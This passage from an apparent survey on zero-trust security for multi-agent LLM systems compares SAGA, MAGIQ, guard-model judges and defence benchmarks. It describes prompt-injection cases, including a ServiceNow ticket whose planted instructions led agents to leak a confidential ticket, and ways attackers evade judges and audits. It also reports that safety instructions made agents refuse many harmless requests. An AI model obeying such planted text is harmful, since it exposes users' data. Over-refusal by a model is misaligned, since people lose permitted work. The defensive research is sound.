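SAGA's threat model includes agents that attackers create, legitimate agents that they take over, and agents that copy themselves or share their keys. The attacker can intercept and invent network messages but can't break the cryptography. The Provider, the certificate authority and the identity service must be honest. Syros and colleagues also assume that users trust one another, which is a strong assumption when the users are a buyer and a supplier.

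They used two protocol-analysis programs, Verifpal and ProVerif, to prove that agent registration is authentic and that communication between agents is authentic and secret. However, Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on SAGA, note in their paper on a later system, *MAGIQ*, that the proofs don't cover how SAGA defines and enforces policies. The claim that an agent cannot exceed its allowance therefore depends on argument and testing.

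SAGA refused seven of the eight attacks in the tests, including attempts to use an expired token, use a token stolen from another agent, and impersonate a registered agent. In the eighth, the attacker had a valid token, and SAGA accepted its requests until the token ran out. Syros and colleagues count this attack as mitigated too, although "limited" would be more accurate. The tests show that the software follows the protocol, but they don't include attacks that the designers failed to anticipate.

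One such attack might use up an agent's keys. The Provider counts keys separately for each pair of agents, so if a rule gives 25 keys to every agent at a company, one employee with four agents could collect 100. The published measurements used a batch of 100 keys, so nobody else could then make first contact until the owner supplied more.

Syros and colleagues explicitly exclude prompt injection from SAGA's goals. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) gives an example of what can then go wrong, in which a malicious agent asks another owner's agent for its travel expenses and a bank account number "for reimbursement", and the other agent supplies both. If the contact policy allows the two agents to talk, SAGA does not stop this exchange, because the policy limits who may ask and how often, but not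 what they may ask for. Verifying who sent a request therefore doesn't establish that the request is permitted, as the pipeline experiment also found with signed approvals.

### What a smaller quota costs

SAGA's individual operations are fast. Avizeh and colleagues used SAGA as the baseline for their own system, and most of these times also appear in their comparison:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
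| Register an owner | 2.3 ms for the owner, 194 ms for the Provider |
| Register an agent | 15.1 ms for the owner, 213 ms for the Provider |
| Check whether contact is allowed | 1.5 ms for the Provider |
| Set up contact | 2.1 ms for the caller, 1.8 ms for the receiver |
| Create a token | 1.0 ms |
| Decrypt a token | 1.2 ms |
| Check a token | about 0.25 ms for each agent |

The journey to the Provider takes much longer. SAGA's overhead for m requests is

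overhead = (R + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where R is the round-trip time between the caller and the Provider, t is about 7 ms of cryptography, and ⌈m/Q⌉ is the number of tokens needed, rounded up. With the caller in Europe and the Provider on the US West Coast, one cycle takes 165 ms, of which roughly 158 ms is travel. For 100 requests, the formula gives:

| Quota | Visits to the Provider | Total overhead | Average per request |
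|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.5 s | 165 ms |
| 10 | 10 | 1.65 s | 16.5 ms |
| 100 | 1 | 0.165 s | 1.65 ms |

A Provider closer to the caller would reduce all these figures. Syros and colleagues estimated them from recorded network delays between regions and did not run agents around the world.

A smaller quota improves security because the caller has to return to the Provider more often. Suppose an attacker takes over the Planner just after it receives a token, and the supplier notices and blocks the Planner at the Provider. The Planner can't collect another key, but the attacker can keep using the existing token unless the billing agent also rejects it. The attacker could make up to 100 more requests if the quota is 100, but at most one if it is 1.

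If nobody notices the attack, the quota matters much less, because the attacker can keep collecting new keys until the Planner's allowance runs out. With 15 keys and a quota of 10 requests per key, the attacker can make up to 150 requests. An owner can therefore limit undetected abuse by reducing the number of keys as well as the quota.

Small quotas also use up keys quickly. At a quota of 1, 100 requests consume a batch of 100 keys. Small quotas make the agents more dependent on the Provider as well, because an outage stops work as soon as the current tokens run out.

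Token lifetime involves the same trade-off. Syros and colleagues estimate that a Provider split into seven parts could serve about 270 million agents. If every agent renewed its token once a day, the Provider would have to handle about 187,500 renewals a minute. If tokens lasted only one minute, the same capacity would serve only about 187,500 agents.

Syros and colleagues report that SAGA did not affect how well agents performed their tasks and added less than 0.6% to the time the language models took. That percentage will rise as models get faster. In a test by Avizeh and colleagues, a Qwen-3.5 model spent 7.3 seconds on a scheduling task, and SAGA's 0.165 seconds would be about 2% of that. Few users would notice either delay.

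### When the Provider gives false answers

SAGA recommends using Raft to run the Provider on several machines that keep identical records. Raft needs 2f + 1 machines to keep working when f of them fail. It tolerates machines that stop working or lose contact, but not Byzantine ones, which may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by deliberately giving false answers or sending conflicting messages to different machines.

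Laws and colleagues, two of whom helped design SAGA, examined what an attacker could do with a Byzantine Provider. They divided the Provider into three parts: a protocol manager that handles messages, an access control engine that makes decisions, and a database. They then carried out 16 attacks, and all succeeded.

A compromised protocol manager could skip the identity check, so a criminal could run untraceable agents. It could also give a malicious caller all of an agent's one-time keys at once, so the caller could contact the agent later without going through the Provider. The access control engine, if compromised, could approve forbidden contact or refuse permitted contact. A compromised database could apply an owner's policy change to the wrong agent and report success. If an owner tried to shut down a rogue agent, the Provider could confirm the request and do nothing.

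A compromised Provider can do damage that lasts after the attack ends. It can copy email addresses and passphrases, which may also work on other sites. It can corrupt a person's registration, and because SAGA permits only one registration per person, repairing the Provider may not restore that person's access. Laws and colleagues gave themselves control of each component from the start, so their attacks show what a takeover can do but not how likely one is.

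They propose several defences. SAGA-BFT replaces the ordinary replicated service with one that tolerates Byzantine faults, which requires 3f + 1 machines. The extra machines are needed for the following reason. With n machines, the system must be able to proceed when f do not answer, so it may have only n − f replies. Up to f of those may be false, leaving n − 2f honest ones. The honest replies must outnumber the false ones, so

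n − 2f > f, which gives n > 3f.

To tolerate one dishonest machine, the service therefore needs four machines instead of Raft's three, and they must exchange many more messages before each decision.

In SAGA-MON, the cloud operator monitors the Provider from outside. The operator records requests and replies, reads the database directly, and checks that each request produced the correct change. If a change is missing, altered or unexplained, the operator can replace the compromised component. SAGA-AUD instead lets owners test the Provider. An owner might shut down a test agent and then try to contact it, or register two agents that are not allowed to communicate and see whether the Provider connects them.

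SAGA-HYB divides owners and agents among separate Providers, or shards. The most sensitive ones go on Byzantine-tolerant shards, and the rest on cheaper, monitored ones. The costs were:

| Design | Throughput compared with SAGA | Added delay per task | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA with Raft | 100% | 0.32 s | No machine gives false answers |
| SAGA-BFT | about 1% | 2.45 s | No more than f of 3f + 1 machines are compromised |
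| SAGA-MON | about 95% | 0.33–0.34 s | The monitor and its records are trustworthy |
| SAGA-AUD | about 85% | 0.33–0.34 s | The Provider can't recognise the tests |
| SAGA-HYB, with 1 of 10 shards Byzantine-tolerant | not comparable | 0.63 s on average | Depends on the shard |

The baseline delay is higher than the earlier 0.165 seconds because this setup put the Provider's database on the opposite coast of the United States from its other components.

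SAGA-BFT's very low throughput partly reflects the choice of software. Laws and colleagues compared two database products, RethinkDB and BigchainDB, so the result combines the slowdown from Byzantine tolerance with the effects of other differences between them. The 2.45-second delay may be acceptable for sensitive work. GPT-5.4-mini took 8.3 seconds in the scheduling task, so the added delay would be noticeable but not prohibitive. SAGA-HYB's average is a little misleading, because agents on the protected shard still wait about as long as they would under SAGA-BFT.

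Monitoring allowed 100 milliseconds for slow records and caught every attack in the experiment after a short delay. The experiment did not include attacks that skip identity checks, which monitoring might miss because it compares requests with database entries. Monitoring also detects an attack only after it has happened, and a few hundred milliseconds may be enough for a caller to obtain keys it should not have.

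The expected time before an audit detects an attack is

δ ÷ (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ),

where δ is the time between rounds of tests, m is the number of tests per round, α is the probability that the Provider attacks any given request, and q is the probability that a test detects an attack on it. With four tests every 15 seconds, q = 1 and α = 0.3, detection takes about 20 seconds on average. If the Provider attacks one request in a thousand, detection takes about 63 minutes.

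Even this is optimistic if the attacker targets a particular victim. The formula assumes that the auditors' requests are as likely to be attacked as anyone else's, and in the experiment the Provider attacked users indiscriminately. A Provider that wanted to harm only the supplier could treat everyone else honestly. It wouldn't need to recognise the auditors, and they would never detect the attack unless the supplier ran its own tests.

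None of these designs stops a compromised Provider from copying private data. SAGA-BFT may even make theft easier by storing the data on more machines. A better solution is to give the Provider less private data. For example, owners already have signing keys, so they could log in by signing a random challenge instead of sending a passphrase.

### Letting owners enforce the limits

Avizeh and colleagues' MAGIQ also reduces what the Provider has to decide. Each owner signs limits on whom an agent may contact and how many messages it may send. To enforce the message limit, the agent starts with a secret value s₀ and repeatedly applies a one-way function H:

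s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), …, sₙ = H(sₙ₋₁).

The owner signs the final value, sₙ. The agent reveals sₙ₋₁ with its first message, and the receiver checks that H(sₙ₋₁) = sₙ. The agent reveals sₙ₋₂ with the next message, and so on. After n messages the values run out, and nobody can produce more because H is infeasible to reverse. The receiver doesn't have to rely on the Provider's count.

Unlike SAGA's designers, Avizeh and colleagues proved that their protocol enforces its policies under their stated assumptions. They also used cryptography that should withstand quantum computers. Sending a message takes 0.03 ms of computation, compared with 1.44 ms for SAGA. However, starting a session requires 88.65 KB of data, compared with SAGA's 2.12 KB, and registration takes the owner about 36 seconds. The protocol added 0.176 seconds to a two-agent task, almost the same as SAGA.

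MAGIQ still needs an honest certificate authority and a Provider that follows the protocol, although the Provider may try to learn from what it sees. It also relies on software on the owner's device to check policies and sign sessions, and on trusted hardware to protect that software. This suits a company that can secure its own devices better than it can supervise an outside Provider, but it may suit an individual with an old laptop less well.

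### A control plane made of language models

SAGA's Provider is ordinary software. *Agentic-ZTA* instead gives access decisions to eight specialised agents, which all run on one shared copy of Llama 3.1. They check matters such as identity, certificates and known threats. If none of the core agents refuses a request, the system combines the agents' trust scores into

T = Σcᵢsᵢ ÷ Σcᵢ,

where sᵢ is agent i's score and cᵢ its stated confidence, both between 0 and 1. The request succeeds if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, such as 0.85 for classified data.

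The weighting gives self-reported confidence enough influence to change whether a request succeeds. Suppose three agents give a score of 1 with confidence 0.95, and a supporting agent gives a score of 0.2. If the supporting agent's confidence is 0.5, T is 0.88 and the request succeeds, but if its confidence is 0.95, T is 0.80 and the request fails.

In a test with 160 artificial requests, the agents reached 95.0% accuracy. They approved three requests they should have refused and refused five they should have approved. Conventional rules based on the same policies made no mistakes. This comparison favours the rules because they covered every case in the test. The paper argues that agents can handle new threats that nobody has written a rule for, but does not test this.

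The rules reached a decision in 0.7 milliseconds. The agents took 45.67 seconds for one refused request and 134.32 seconds for an approved request that needed both core and supporting agents. Fifty simultaneous requests took 82 minutes. The researchers had no graphics processor, which would have made the model faster, but even a hundredfold speedup would leave the approved request at 1.3 seconds. They acknowledge that the prototype can't enforce access in real time.

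They also state that they did not test prompt injection. This is a serious omission because each agent reads details of the request and retrieved policies as part of its prompt. Letting any one core agent block a request protects against a single bad judgement, but less so against text that misleads all the core agents, which share one model. The survey's self-driving car, with a cloud LLM as its policy engine, has the same weakness.

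### Where the trust goes

Zero trust moves trust into a smaller set of components. In SAGA, the billing agent has to trust the Provider, the certificate authority, the identity service and its own token-checking software, but it no longer has to trust the network or the Planner's claimed identity.

The benefit of zero trust depends on the number of agents, as an invented example shows. If each agent in a perimeter system has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, and any compromised agent opens the whole system, then with 20 agents the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%. Moving to zero trust with a control plane that has a 5% chance of compromise reduces the risk to the whole system from 33% to 5%. With three agents, the original risk is only about 6%, so the improvement is small. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of zero trust, because a compromised agent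 can still do harm within its own permissions.

The control plane also has to be easier to secure than the agents. Keeping it small helps, but a small policy engine isn't enough. In the Byzantine experiments, only two of the 16 attacks came from the access control engine, while the protocol manager and the database accounted for seven each. A careful review of the policy rules that neglected the database would have missed many of these attacks.

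Deterministic software is also much easier to replicate and audit. SAGA-BFT can compare machines because honest ones should reach the same result, and SAGA-MON can calculate the correct database change for each request. Two honest copies of a language model may disagree, and an auditor may have no exact answer to check them against. Replication has the same limit as using two guard models built on one LLM. If four identical machines share a software flaw, an attacker may be able to use the same exploit on each.

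Trusting an organisation is riskier when it combines roles that were meant to be separate. SAGA's design uses an outside certificate authority, but its prototype ran the authority as part of the Provider. In a deployment that did the same, an attacker who took over the Provider could also issue false certificates and impersonate owners.

SAGA has no finished protocol for connecting several Providers, so a buyer and a supplier would also have to agree on who runs the one they share. They could depend on it less by exchanging certificates in person or over a channel they already trust. If the Planner accepted only the certificate it had on file for the supplier, a compromised Provider could still prevent contact, but it couldn't substitute a fraudster's billing agent.

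## Measurements of training cost and running cost

SAGA adds less than a fifth of a second to a typical task, while *Agentic-ZTA* takes 46 to 134 seconds to decide on a request. Both are zero-trust designs, so it is hard to assign zero trust a single running cost. Liu and colleagues nevertheless repeat a common generalisation in their table, which rates perimeter security as high in training cost and moderate in running cost, and zero trust as low in training cost and high in running cost.

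The paper rates perimeter defences "high" on training cost because they need human annotators, many sample attacks and extra computation, while zero trust can mostly use models as they are. For running cost, it compares a perimeter's occasional rule updates and hardware maintenance with zero trust's constant authentication, monitoring and coordination.

### What each kind of training requires

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its loss L, a measure of its errors. In adversarial training, the developer first looks for the disturbance δ to an input x that increases the loss most, then trains the model on the disturbed input. The aim is to find

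min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(θ, x + δ)].

Most of the extra cost comes from the inner search. If the search takes ten steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, this stage of training requires about eleven times as much computation as it otherwise would. The method by Xhonneux and others reduces the computation needed for the search because it doesn't have to try one wording after another. In AdversaFlow, another system Liu and colleagues describe, experts create and inspect attacks interactively, which adds staff time. Developers can apply adversarial training in a short final stage, so the elevenfold increase need not apply to the whole cost of building a model.

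Preference tuning requires people to compare pairs of answers. From their choices, the developer trains a second model to give each answer a score r, so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores, which requires generating and scoring many new answers. At a hypothetical $1 per comparison, 50,000 comparisons would cost $50,000, not including computing. Developers also use preference tuning to make models helpful and would pay for much of it even if nobody attacked the model, so only the part done for security counts here.

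Differential privacy changes how the model learns from each batch of examples. Normally, the software adds up the adjustments that all the examples suggest. The private version has to calculate each example's adjustment gᵢ separately, shorten any that exceed a limit C, and add random noise. For a batch of B examples, the update is

(1 ÷ B) × (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise).

The separate calculations take extra time or memory, and the noise tends to make the model less accurate unless the developer uses larger batches. Neither makes the model better at recognising injected instructions, so a company worried only about prompt injection has no reason to use either.

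### Who pays for the training

The invoice company probably rents its model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which pays for adversarial training and preference tuning and spreads the cost over all its customers. The company pays a small share through the price of each request, whichever security approach it chooses. A company that downloads an open model also gets the developer's training without paying for it directly. The "high" rating therefore applies mainly to organisations that train or fine-tune their own models.

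Some zero-trust systems also require training a specialised guard model. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes one that reads every tool result and keeps only the passages relevant to the user's task. It then treats those passages as trusted when it judges later results.

They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on one Nvidia A40 graphics processor (GPU). They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, a LoRA correction of rank 8, the size they used, has

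2 × 8 × 4,000 = 64,000

trainable numbers instead of 16 million. The data probably took more work than the training run. Zhang and Lu started with a public collection of tool-using tasks, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the tool results because many were meaningless, and inserted both attacks and harmless distractions such as advertisements.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks in shopping, daily life and software development, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 50.2% of the time. The trained guard reduced this to 3.6%. When Zhang and Lu replaced the guard with an untrained GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 23.7%, and with an untrained Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, it was 35.1%. Skipping the training to save money would therefore have lost about 43% of the reduction in successful attacks with GPT-4o-mini and about 68% with Qwen3-Coder.

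ATrust is only partly zero-trust. It checks every tool result, but a passage it accepts gains influence over later checks, as it would inside a perimeter. Its training cost fits the table poorly under either label, because a zero-trust system that includes it needs training, and a perimeter that includes it needs only a small training run. The same guard worked with five different agent models, so a company could change its main model without training a new guard.

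### The price of an enclave

Most of the overhead of a hardware enclave comes when the model is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it by running the same models on the same machine with and without the protection. The protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% in well-configured systems, and by 30–40% with standard software or an unfavourable workload. Training on eight GPUs had an overhead of 10–13%.

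They convincingly attribute the wide range to the number of jobs the main processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time, and their test program sent about 181 jobs for each step of a model's output. The time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the jobs into one submission, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

The difference matters for a budget. A 3% loss means that a company needs about 3% more GPUs to do the same work. If the loss is 35%, it needs

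1 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.54

times as many, or 54% more. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but earlier results on other hardware are similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. For enclaves on ordinary processors, it reported losses below 10% and delays up to 20% longer.

An enclave may add more to the running cost of systems with several models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that had to load different models in turn because they did not all fit in its memory. The GPU did 45–70% more work without the enclave. Most of the difference came from encrypting and decrypting the models each time they moved onto the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured an encrypted transfer speed of about 10 gigabytes per second on the newer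 B200, so loading a 20-gigabyte model would take at least two seconds. The invoice company could avoid this repeated loading if all four agents shared one model, or if each model stayed loaded on its own GPU.

Guard models may also be expensive to protect. They typically process a long input and produce a short verdict. Asad and Grunseid found high penalties for such work when a model was spread over several GPUs, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the input. A guard small enough for one GPU would avoid that traffic. The measurements also exclude attestation and start-up time, which would matter more in a zero-trust system that restarts its agents often.

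### Fixed rules are cheap, and model judges are not

Checks that use ordinary software take very little time. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per policy decision, based on only nine test requests. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports decisions in a few microseconds. Issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, but one credential can cover several requests.

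In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) measured fixed checks and model judges in the same four-layer design. The layers are a sandbox, a judge that compares each tool call with the user's task, signed tokens for messages between agents, and a log that agents cannot alter. Checking a token and the format of a message took less than 0.02 milliseconds. Starting the sandbox took about 1 millisecond, and saving a log entry took about 4 milliseconds.

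The judge took far longer. Ge tested several models on 457 malicious tool calls and 464 legitimate ones, in Chinese and in a machine translation into English. The ranges below cover both languages, and the delays are medians:

| Judge | Attacks blocked | False blocks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-MNLI, a small classifier | 8–10% | 0% | 0.20–0.26 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94–96% | 28–29% | 0.48–0.50 s |
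| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 38% | 0.64–0.72 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98–99% | 10–20% | 0.88–1.16 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93–95% | 3–12% | 1.02–1.13 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95–97% | 24–34% | 1.98–2.17 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 92–93% | 2–7% | 2.78–3.00 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95–96% | 6–10% | 2.66–2.98 s |

The last two rows are cascades, in which a second model reviews only the calls that the first one flags. The cascade blocks a call only if both models flag it. This lets through many legitimate calls that the first model alone would have blocked, but also any attack that either model misses.

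Some of the delay is avoidable because it comes from requiring the judges to give a one-sentence reason after each verdict. When Ge limited Qwen3.5-9B's output to ten tokens (short pieces of text), its delay on the Chinese calls fell from 1.98 to 0.30 seconds, and the share of attacks it blocked hardly changed. But staff who review a block then have less explanation for it.

The cascades would also be faster in ordinary use. About half the calls in the test were attacks, so the second model had to review roughly 60% of them. If only 1% of calls were attacks, the first model would pass on about

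0.01 × 0.965 + 0.99 × 0.341 ≈ 0.35,

or 35%, at the rates for Chinese. Most calls would then take about two seconds instead of nearly three.

False blocks are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tool calls are malicious. At its rates for Chinese, which were its better ones, GPT-4o-mini would block 93 malicious calls and 317 legitimate ones, so more than three-quarters of its blocks would be mistakes. With the better cascade, about two-thirds of blocks would still be mistakes. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start to approve everything, which would remove the protection.

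These results probably overstate how well the judges perform, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the test cases and the attacks did not adapt to the judge. In a test of 30 calls that Ge designed to evade detection, GPT-4o-mini blocked 50%, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each blocked 63%. The hardest calls to detect were those that claimed some kind of authority, and the judges caught only 30–50% of them. The fraudster's note in the invoice example is an attack of this type.

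The models in the table are also small or old. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still take time to read each request and answer. The results support a "high" rating for zero trust's running cost only if the system uses a model to judge most requests. A perimeter that screened every message with the same model would be just as slow.

### Unfinished tasks as a running cost

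Zhang and Lu measured running cost in tokens, which most providers use to set their prices. ATrust used 9–16% more tokens than an undefended agent, depending on the benchmark and whether there was an attack. Zhang and Lu compared its token use with that of only two other defences. One repeats the user's request after every tool call, and the other is PIGuard, the detector that Nasr and colleagues also tested.

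On AgentDyn, without attacks, repeating the request used 139% more tokens. PIGuard used 4% fewer, which looks like a saving until one sees how many tasks the agent finished. The comparison of completed work covers more defences, including PromptArmor, another filter, and DRIFT and AuthGraph, which restrict an agent's tool calls. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
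|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeated request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptArmor | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| AuthGraph | 51.0% | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| ATrust | 63.3% | 61.1% | 4.4% |

A company pays for tokens even when the task fails, so a more useful measure is

tokens used ÷ tasks completed.

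By this measure, PIGuard cost about five times as much as no defence, repeating the request cost twice as much, and ATrust cost slightly less than no defence. The measure excludes the damage from successful attacks, which a defence is meant to prevent, but it shows why a low token cost can be misleading.

CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks because they often depend on legitimate instructions that the agent finds only after CaMeL has fixed its plan. It completed 32–52% of tasks on the simpler AgentDojo benchmark, depending on the model. CaMeL might therefore suit a company with routine, predictable work, but probably not one whose agents have to explore websites.

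The comparison favours ATrust because its designers ran it and most of the attacks were not aimed at its method. The attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini rose from 3.6% to 12.1% when Zhang and Lu added a sentence declaring all the sources trusted and useful, and to 8.3% under an automated attack. Both rates are well below 50.2%, but a company should use them rather than 3.6% when it estimates its losses.

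### When caution reduces cooperation

Security measures can also make agents less likely to help one another. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents. They sent one agent a malicious message meant to make the group mix chemicals that would explode, and counted how often the laboratory survived.

The study tested two kinds of defence. Safety instructions told every agent to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" gave every agent a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious request. Each kind had a passive version, in which agents only refused, and an active version, in which they also tried to stop the attack from spreading.

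To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and recorded how often they complied. The averages over five models were:

| Defence | Laboratory survived | Agents cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

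The instructions made the laboratory safer but caused agents to refuse many harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of these requests without the instructions and 16.7% with them. The vaccines had no such effect on average, and the active vaccine also gave the best protection. An example of good behaviour may have helped the agents distinguish dangerous requests from merely odd ones.

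Some models did worse than the averages suggest. Passive vaccines did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose laboratory survived half the time with or without them, and safety instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently. Willingness to follow odd instructions is also only a rough measure of how well a team works, because an agent that questions such instructions can still cooperate well.

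Neither defence required training or an extra model, so the direct cost was a few more tokens in each agent's prompt. The loss of cooperation would add costs elsewhere in the budget, because staff would have to repeat some tasks or finish them by hand. Security does not have to reduce cooperation this much, since one additional model call removed most of the false blocks in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*.

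### Eighteen checks on one invoice

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that one invoice leads to 18 requests that the system must check: eight reads and writes, six messages between agents, three database searches and one payment. If the checks run one after another, the total delay is the number of checks multiplied by the time for each:

| Type of check | Time per check | Total for 18 checks |
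|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1.5 ms | 27 ms |
| Fast model judge | 490 ms | 8.8 s |
| Cascade of two judges | 2.9 s | 52 s |

The 1.5 milliseconds is an assumed time that covers the policy decision and a short trip across the company's network. The other two times are close to Ge's measurements.

A company that has 30 days to pay an invoice can easily wait 52 seconds. A customer who is talking to an agent may not wait nine. For the invoice company, the false blocks would be much more troublesome than the delay. If each check wrongly stops 1.9% of legitimate requests, the best rate for a cascade, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that a legitimate invoice meets at least one false block is

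1 − (1 − 0.019)¹⁸ ≈ 0.29.

At 1,000 invoices a day, staff would have to deal with about 290. The true number might be lower, because one unusual invoice could cause several of the mistakes, but it would still be far too high for most finance departments.

The company could instead use fixed rules for 17 requests and the cascade only for the payment. The total delay would be about 2.9 seconds, and roughly 19 invoices a day would need attention. Ge also recommends varying the checks by risk, but suggests the small classifier for less risky requests. Since that classifier missed more than 90% of attacks and took about 200 milliseconds, fixed rules seem better wherever the company can write them.

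### When the extra checks pay for themselves

A company can combine these costs in a simple rule. Let S be the amount by which zero trust reduces expected losses in a year, F the fixed yearly cost, n the number of tasks, c the cost of checking one task, and b the average cost of false blocks per task. Zero trust is worth its cost when

S > F + n(c + b).

Each of these figures should be a difference from the company's present system. If the company already pays for a firewall and will keep it, F should not include the firewall's cost.

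Here is a second illustrative example, again with invented figures. Suppose that one invoice in 10,000 leads to a fraudulent payment of $45,000, and that zero trust would prevent all of these. The expected saving is

$45,000 ÷ 10,000 = $4.50 per invoice.

Fixed costs are $200,000 a year. Checking each invoice costs $0.05. The checks also stop 2% of legitimate invoices, each of which takes $10 of staff time to resolve. This adds $0.20 per invoice on average, bringing the cost to $0.25 per invoice on top of the fixed costs.

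| Invoices a year | Expected saving | Total cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $90,000 | $205,000 | −$115,000 |
| 100,000 | $450,000 | $225,000 | +$225,000 |

The company breaks even at

$200,000 ÷ ($4.50 − $0.25) ≈ 47,000 invoices a year.

The result is equally sensitive to how well the defence works and how often it blocks invoices by mistake. If the defence prevented only half the fraud, the saving would fall to $2.25 per invoice and the company would need 100,000 invoices to break even. If the company used the cascade for all 18 checks and 29% of invoices needed $10 of attention, the cost of false blocks would rise to $2.90 per invoice. The company would then need about 129,000 invoices to break even, even with perfect protection and no increase in the cost of checking.

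Zero trust may still be worthwhile for a small company if its payments are large. With 20,000 invoices a year, the investment would pay for itself if it saved more than $10.25 per invoice. Some losses depend little on the number of tasks. A single leak of a customer database could ruin a company that processes very few invoices, so it should estimate S for the whole year instead of multiplying a typical loss by n. An average may also understate the risk to a company that could not survive one bad year.

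F is the hardest figure to estimate because much of it is staff time. Staff have to list every agent and tool, write the policies, connect the enforcement points, and update all of this when the work changes. Liu and colleagues name heavy demands on technical staff as one limitation of zero trust but don't say how many people or hours it requires. Google took several years to put most of the basics of BeyondCorp in place, but it was changing the access system of a huge company, so its experience is of little use for estimating the cost for four agents.

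*Agentic-ZTA* could save some of this work, since its agents decide without administrator-written rules, but it gives no estimate of the hours saved. A cheaper compromise may be to have a model draft the rules and a person approve them, as in Progent.

In the invoice example, the $200,000 might pay for one engineer at $150,000 and $50,000 of software. If the work needed a second engineer at the same salary, the break-even point would rise from about 47,000 to 82,000 invoices a year. A company with several multi-LLM systems could lower the cost per system by using the same engineers and policy engine for all of them.

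## Evidence from incidents and deployed systems

The invoice calculation used an invented rate of one fraudulent payment per 10,000 invoices. The real rate can't be estimated from published incidents, because nobody counts the systems where nothing went wrong. The incidents can still show what companies trusted by default and, occasionally, which control affected the outcome. Only one of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 depends on an agent enlisting another agent in the same company, and that case has no known victim.

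### Agents that could enlist one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as IT tickets, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, found that these agents could enlist one another even when nobody had put them in the same workflow. The Hacker News reported the finding in *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (November 2025).

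Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported "agent discovery", agents published to the same channel automatically joined one team, and every published agent was visible to its teammates. When one agent couldn't finish a job, an orchestrator looked for a teammate that could. Many administrators didn't realise they had created a team.

In Costello's demonstration, a user with few privileges wrote a ticket that contained instructions for any agent reading it. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent had few powers, but another agent on its team could edit records. Together they copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to grant a user administrator rights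 and to send data out by email.

By default, the agents act with the privileges of the person who starts the conversation, even when someone else wrote the text they read, so an identity check would have allowed the request.

AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams, each with one kind of task, and having a person approve every record change and outgoing email. Approval works only if the administrator notices that the proposed edit is unrelated to categorising a ticket. A rule tied to the task, like those in Progent, might be more dependable, since categorising one ticket shouldn't require copying another. Costello doesn't report how often any of these measures works.

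ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Customers can change all of these settings, but those who didn't know about them were trusting every agent on the team without having decided to. AppOmni had a reason to stress the danger, because the same article promoted its product for detecting such attacks, but ServiceNow's confirmation makes the basic finding credible.

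### The keys held by a sales chatbot

Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. To work with its customers' other software, it held OAuth tokens, which let one application use another without a password. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how intruders used stolen tokens between about 8 and 18 August 2025 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold sales and customer records. The intruders then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might give access to further systems.

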